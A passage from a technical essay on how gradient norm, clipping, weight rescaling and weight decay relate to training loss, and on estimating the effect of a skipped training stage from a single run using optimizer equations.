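| Weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, AdamW, 16.8 billion tokens | higher | higher | raises the loss |
| Ordinary to corrected weight decay, AdamW | lower | lower | raises the loss |

If the gradient norm had a single constant effect on the loss, and every change affected the loss only through the gradient norm, the values in the last column would agree. The gradient norm's effect might vary with the length of training, but each change also affects the loss in other ways, and that is enough to explain why the values differ.

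Controlling for those routes would require measuring the size of the updates, the weight norm, the curvature and anything else the learning rate affects. As already described, controlling for these quantities could also remove part of the gradient norm's own effect.

Runs with different schedules can still help with a narrower part of question B, which is whether the coefficient on the squared gradient norm follows the learning rate, as the first-order formula predicts. The analyst can compare the coefficients at the same step under two schedules, although confounding by the weights may also differ between the two groups of runs.

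### Intervening on a metric

Answering question B directly requires changing the gradient norm while leaving the schedule alone. Clipping is the most practical way. With a limit of $c$, the software replaces the gradient by

$$\tilde g_t = g_t\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right).$$

An experimenter could train two copies of a checkpoint on the same batches, clipping gradients in only one, and repeat this with several seeds. The difference in loss would be the effect of clipping over those steps.

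In plain gradient descent, clipping a gradient of norm 2 to a norm of 1 produces the same update as halving the learning rate for that step. With Adam, clipping also reduces the influence of unusual batches on the running averages, which changes later updates. In both cases, clipping does not change how steep the loss is at the current weights, so the recorded norm before clipping stays the same until the altered updates have moved the weights.

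Semenov and colleagues tested clipping with Schedule-Free AdamW, whose developers had advised against it. Without clipping, the loss was unstable, with many spikes. Halving the learning rate largely removed the instability, but the best clipped run still reached a lower loss. Clipping therefore helped in this setting, and part of the benefit seems to come from smaller updates.

Rescaling the weights also changes the gradient norm. If a layer feeds directly into a normalization layer, multiplying its weights by $c=\tfrac12$ leaves the loss unchanged but doubles the gradient with respect to those weights. In plain gradient descent, it also quadruples the effective learning rate.

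The experimenter can cancel that side effect by multiplying the layer's learning rate by $c^2$. Without weight decay, the next update is then

$$c\,\theta - c^2\eta\,\frac{g}{c} = c\,(\theta - \eta g).$$

The new weights are again $c$ times what they would have been, so the network computes the same function at every later step. The layer's gradient norm is twice as large for the rest of the run, but the loss does not change. Whether the gradient norm "affects" the loss in such a layer therefore depends on which learning rate the experimenter holds fixed, the scheduled or the effective one.

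Changing the weight decay alters the weights more gradually, and the result depends on when the analyst measures it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) compares runs with and without weight decay on the same learning-rate schedule. The run with weight decay had a higher loss at first but a lower loss at the end. Without weight decay, the weights kept growing, so each update changed their direction less.

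Defazio's correction of weight decay changed the gradient norm, the weight norm and the loss together, so it cannot show which of the two norms affected the loss. He also tuned the peak learning rate separately for the ordinary and corrected optimizers, which is a fair way to compare them but allows their schedules to differ.

### Estimating the effect of a training stage from one run

When a second run is too expensive, an analyst who has the weights and gradients can try to calculate its result. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* how a finished model would have behaved without one stage of its training. In their counterfactual, the optimizer skips every update in that stage, and the later steps keep their original batches and learning rates.

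The calculation is simplest for one skipped step $t$ in plain gradient descent. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between the actual weights after step $k$ and the weights without the skipped update. Then

$$\delta_t = -\eta_t g_t, \qquad \delta_k \approx (I-\eta_k H_k)\,\delta_{k-1}\quad\text{for } k>t,$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch $k$. With a learning rate of 0.001, a difference in a direction of curvature 100 shrinks by 10 per cent per step and has almost vanished after 50 steps. In a flat direction it persists to the end. Multiplying the final difference by the gradient of the final loss gives the estimated effect of the step on that loss. For a whole stage, Zhang and colleagues add up the estimates for its steps. Their full version also tracks momentum and weight decay.

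The same algebra applies to question A. In plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate at step $t$ removes half of that update, so the estimated effect of halving it is half that of skipping the step. This calculation accounts for how the change affects all later updates, unlike the one-step approximation for a single batch.

The method does not need overlap, because the counterfactual comes from the optimizer's equations instead of from other rows in the log. The update rule itself is not in doubt, since the training code contains it. The assumptions lie in the approximations:

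- The gradient changes in proportion to the weights, so the curvature along the actual path also applies to the path without the stage.
- Averages of products of gradients can replace the second derivatives, which are too expensive to compute in full. Such averages can never represent negative curvature, so in plain gradient descent the calculation misses directions in which a small difference would grow.
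- Each layer's effect can be calculated separately, or even from the last layer alone.

Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining without the stage. The table gives the correlation between the two across test examples for models trained in three stages on different data.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
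| Hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

A high correlation shows that the method ranks the test examples well, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were double the true effect. The retraining checks also tested only changes to the data, not to the learning rate. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold partway through training on digits, the estimated effects of later steps shrank, as they expected, but they did not retrain to check the size of that change.

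They also derive an upper bound on the error in the final state:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{L D^2}{2\Lambda}\,e^{2\eta\Lambda(T-t_1)} .$$

Here $D$ is the total size of the skipped updates, $L$ limits how fast the curvature can change, $\Lambda$ limits how fast small differences can grow, $\eta$ is the highest learning rate, and $T-t_1$ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\Lambda=10$, the exponential factor is about 7 for a stage that starts 100 steps before the end and about 22,000 for one that starts 500 steps before. The actual error may be far below the bound, but we can conclude little from the bound about how warmup affects the final loss.
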